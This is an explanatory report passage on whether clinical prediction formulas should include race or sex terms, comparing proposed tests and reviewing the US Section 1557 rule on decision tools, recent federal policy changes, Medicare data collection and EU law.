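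An access indicator avoids the most serious ethical objection to using race but has the worst practical problems. Sex has the fewest practical problems, and leaving it out can do harm. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that tools that predict reoffending without using gender overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's, which can lead courts to jail women who are unlikely to reoffend.

### Tests for keeping a group variable

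Vyas and colleagues propose asking whether a race term rests on robust evidence, whether it has a plausible causal mechanism, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities. Manski asks only whether the characteristic is easy to observe and improves predictions enough to change some decisions. The table applies these tests to four formulas, treating sex the same way as race.

| Group term | Predicts the outcome in new data? | Cause known? | Likely effect on the group's care |
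|---|---|---|---|
| Race in the kidney stone score | No | No | Less testing for Black patients |
| Race in the 2009 kidney equation | Yes, but the term was too large in one test | No | Later transplant listing for Black patients |
| Race in the advanced breast cancer model | Tested only on the data used to fit it | No | More imaging for Black women |
| Sex in the liver score | Yes | Largely, through muscle mass | More transplants for women |

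Both approaches support dropping race from the kidney stone score and keeping sex in the liver score. They differ on the kidney equation. Manski's test favours a smaller race term until a better measurement replaces it, but the term fails two of Vyas and colleagues' questions.

Requiring a known cause before including race would leave the breast cancer model's error uncorrected. Nobody has established why Black women have more advanced cancers than their other risk factors predict, but the model without race predicted 39% fewer of these cancers in this group than occurred. The requirement is also hard to meet in principle. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that statisticians struggle to define a causal effect of race, because it means imagining the same person with a different race.

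The question about inequity is easier to apply, but it would allow a term that brings a disadvantaged group more care and rule out an equally accurate term that brings the group less. This difference is reasonable if a missed treatment is much worse than an unnecessary one. It is less reasonable for the urinary infection calculator, where more care means more catheters for children who do not need them.

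Evidence about inequity is also scarce. *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, a US evidence review from 2023, searched 11,500 citations and found only 58 eligible studies. Seventeen examined how an algorithm affected disparities and 44 examined ways to reduce bias or disparities, including three that did both. For most formulas, anyone answering the third question has to rely on reasoning or simulation.

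None of these tests is reliable if the recorded outcome is wrong. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict only doctor-diagnosed diabetes, with race and ethnicity among its inputs, then checked it against blood tests as well as diagnoses. It underestimated risk in every group, and most among Black, Asian and Hispanic people. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which Manski quotes, Obermeyer and colleagues advise developers to examine the outcome before the inputs, and accept that race may help a model that predicts the right outcome.

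In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) leaves the decision to the health system leaders who buy the tools. The paper gives them criteria for keeping race or ancestry in a model, a pre-purchase checklist, and sample contract clauses. It also requires them to monitor disparities once a tool is in use, which would catch an outdated race or ancestry term. Runquist notes that the evidence is strongest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

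### The US rule on decision tools

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that explicitly applies this ban to decision tools. The section on these tools, 45 CFR 92.210, is still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It imposes three duties on hospitals, doctors, insurers and others covered by the law:

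- They must not discriminate through the use of patient care decision support tools.
- They must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- For each such tool, they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The ban on discrimination took effect on 5 July 2024 and the other two duties on 1 May 2025. The rule covers more than AI. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a law firm's summary, lists flowcharts, formulas, equations and calculators among the tools covered.

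The rule does not ban race terms. While HHS was preparing it, the American Hospital Association asked the department to support appropriate uses of race and not to deter hospitals from using helpful algorithms. The department's civil rights office was more sceptical. It said that tools with race as an explicit input may contribute to discrimination and lead to poorer health, according to an article in the National Law Review.

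*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights, explains what the office expects of health care organisations. To find risky tools, an organisation might read published research, ask vendors about inputs, or test whether a tool's output changes with the patient's recorded race. To reduce the risk, it might train staff, let them override the tool, audit its results or tell patients about it. The office expects more of a large hospital than of a small practice. It is also more suspicious of tools that use race than of those that use age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose and may need little mitigation.

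The letter uses the old kidney equation as an example. A hospital that keeps using it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients recorded as Black do not get fewer specialist referrals or transplant listings than they would if recorded as non-Black. The simplest way to comply is to switch to a race-free equation.

The duties to identify tools and reduce risk apply to tools that use a protected characteristic as an input, whether or not their predictions are biased. PREVENT includes age and sex, so both duties apply. The algorithm that predicted health costs did not use race, so its racial bias would not have triggered them, although the general ban would still apply. An indicator for delayed care or trouble paying would not trigger the duties either, because neither is a protected characteristic. Similarly, testing whether the output changes with race would flag the race-aware breast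 cancer model but not the race-unaware one, which underestimated Black women's risk. To find such errors, an organisation has to compare predictions with outcomes in each group.

The organisation that uses the tool is responsible for it. McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools* reports that HHS rejected requests to make developers share the liability or bear it instead. A small clinic can therefore be liable for a formula it could neither inspect nor change, though the reasonable-efforts standard takes its resources into account. Under the eCFR text, enforcement follows the procedures for older civil rights laws and can end in the loss of federal funding.

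### Changes since 2024

On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule because they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force. Section 92.210, which covers decision tools, is not on the list.

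The federal government is also cutting back disparate-impact liability, under which a policy can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate this liability as far as possible. The Justice Department's revised regulations, published in the Federal Register (2025) that December, follow the order. In July 2026, HHS removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

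LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, reports that HHS made the change without asking for public comment. HHS also removed a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were underserving. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue for disparate impact under Title VI, so people with such complaints now have almost no recourse under that law.

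LeadingAge notes that the changes are limited to Title VI, so they do not amend Section 92.210. They may still affect how HHS applies it. A model with a race term treats patients differently by race on its face, whereas a race-free model that underestimates one group's risk usually does so unintentionally. If HHS concentrates on intentional discrimination, organisations will probably see race terms as the greater legal risk, even where removing them makes predictions worse.

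It is unclear how strictly HHS will enforce the rule. The American College of Radiology said before the May 2025 deadline that changing priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions harder to judge. Runquist's November 2026 paper also describes federal requirements as narrowing.

### Race data on Medicare forms

Medicare decided in July 2025 to stop collecting race and ethnicity on several forms. Anyone working only with data from those forms cannot add a race term to a model or check how a race-free model performs in each racial or ethnic group.

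The change therefore makes some of the government's advice harder to follow. The HHS Office for Civil Rights suggests auditing tools in real use and monitoring them for discrimination. Hospitals can still do this with their own records, but many have too few events in each group, and national data such as Medicare's would help fill the gap. The change hurts critics of race terms as much as defenders, since critics such as Vyas and colleagues want race kept in descriptive statistics so that researchers can study inequities.

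### The European Union

EU law restricts the data needed for race terms but does not ban the terms outright. The General Data Protection Regulation treats ethnic origin and health as sensitive data, which organisations may process only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that use AI, to examine their data for bias. If other data would not be enough to detect and correct that bias, the Act lets them process sensitive data under strict safeguards. Runquist includes a brief guide to how the paper's recommendations correspond to the Act.
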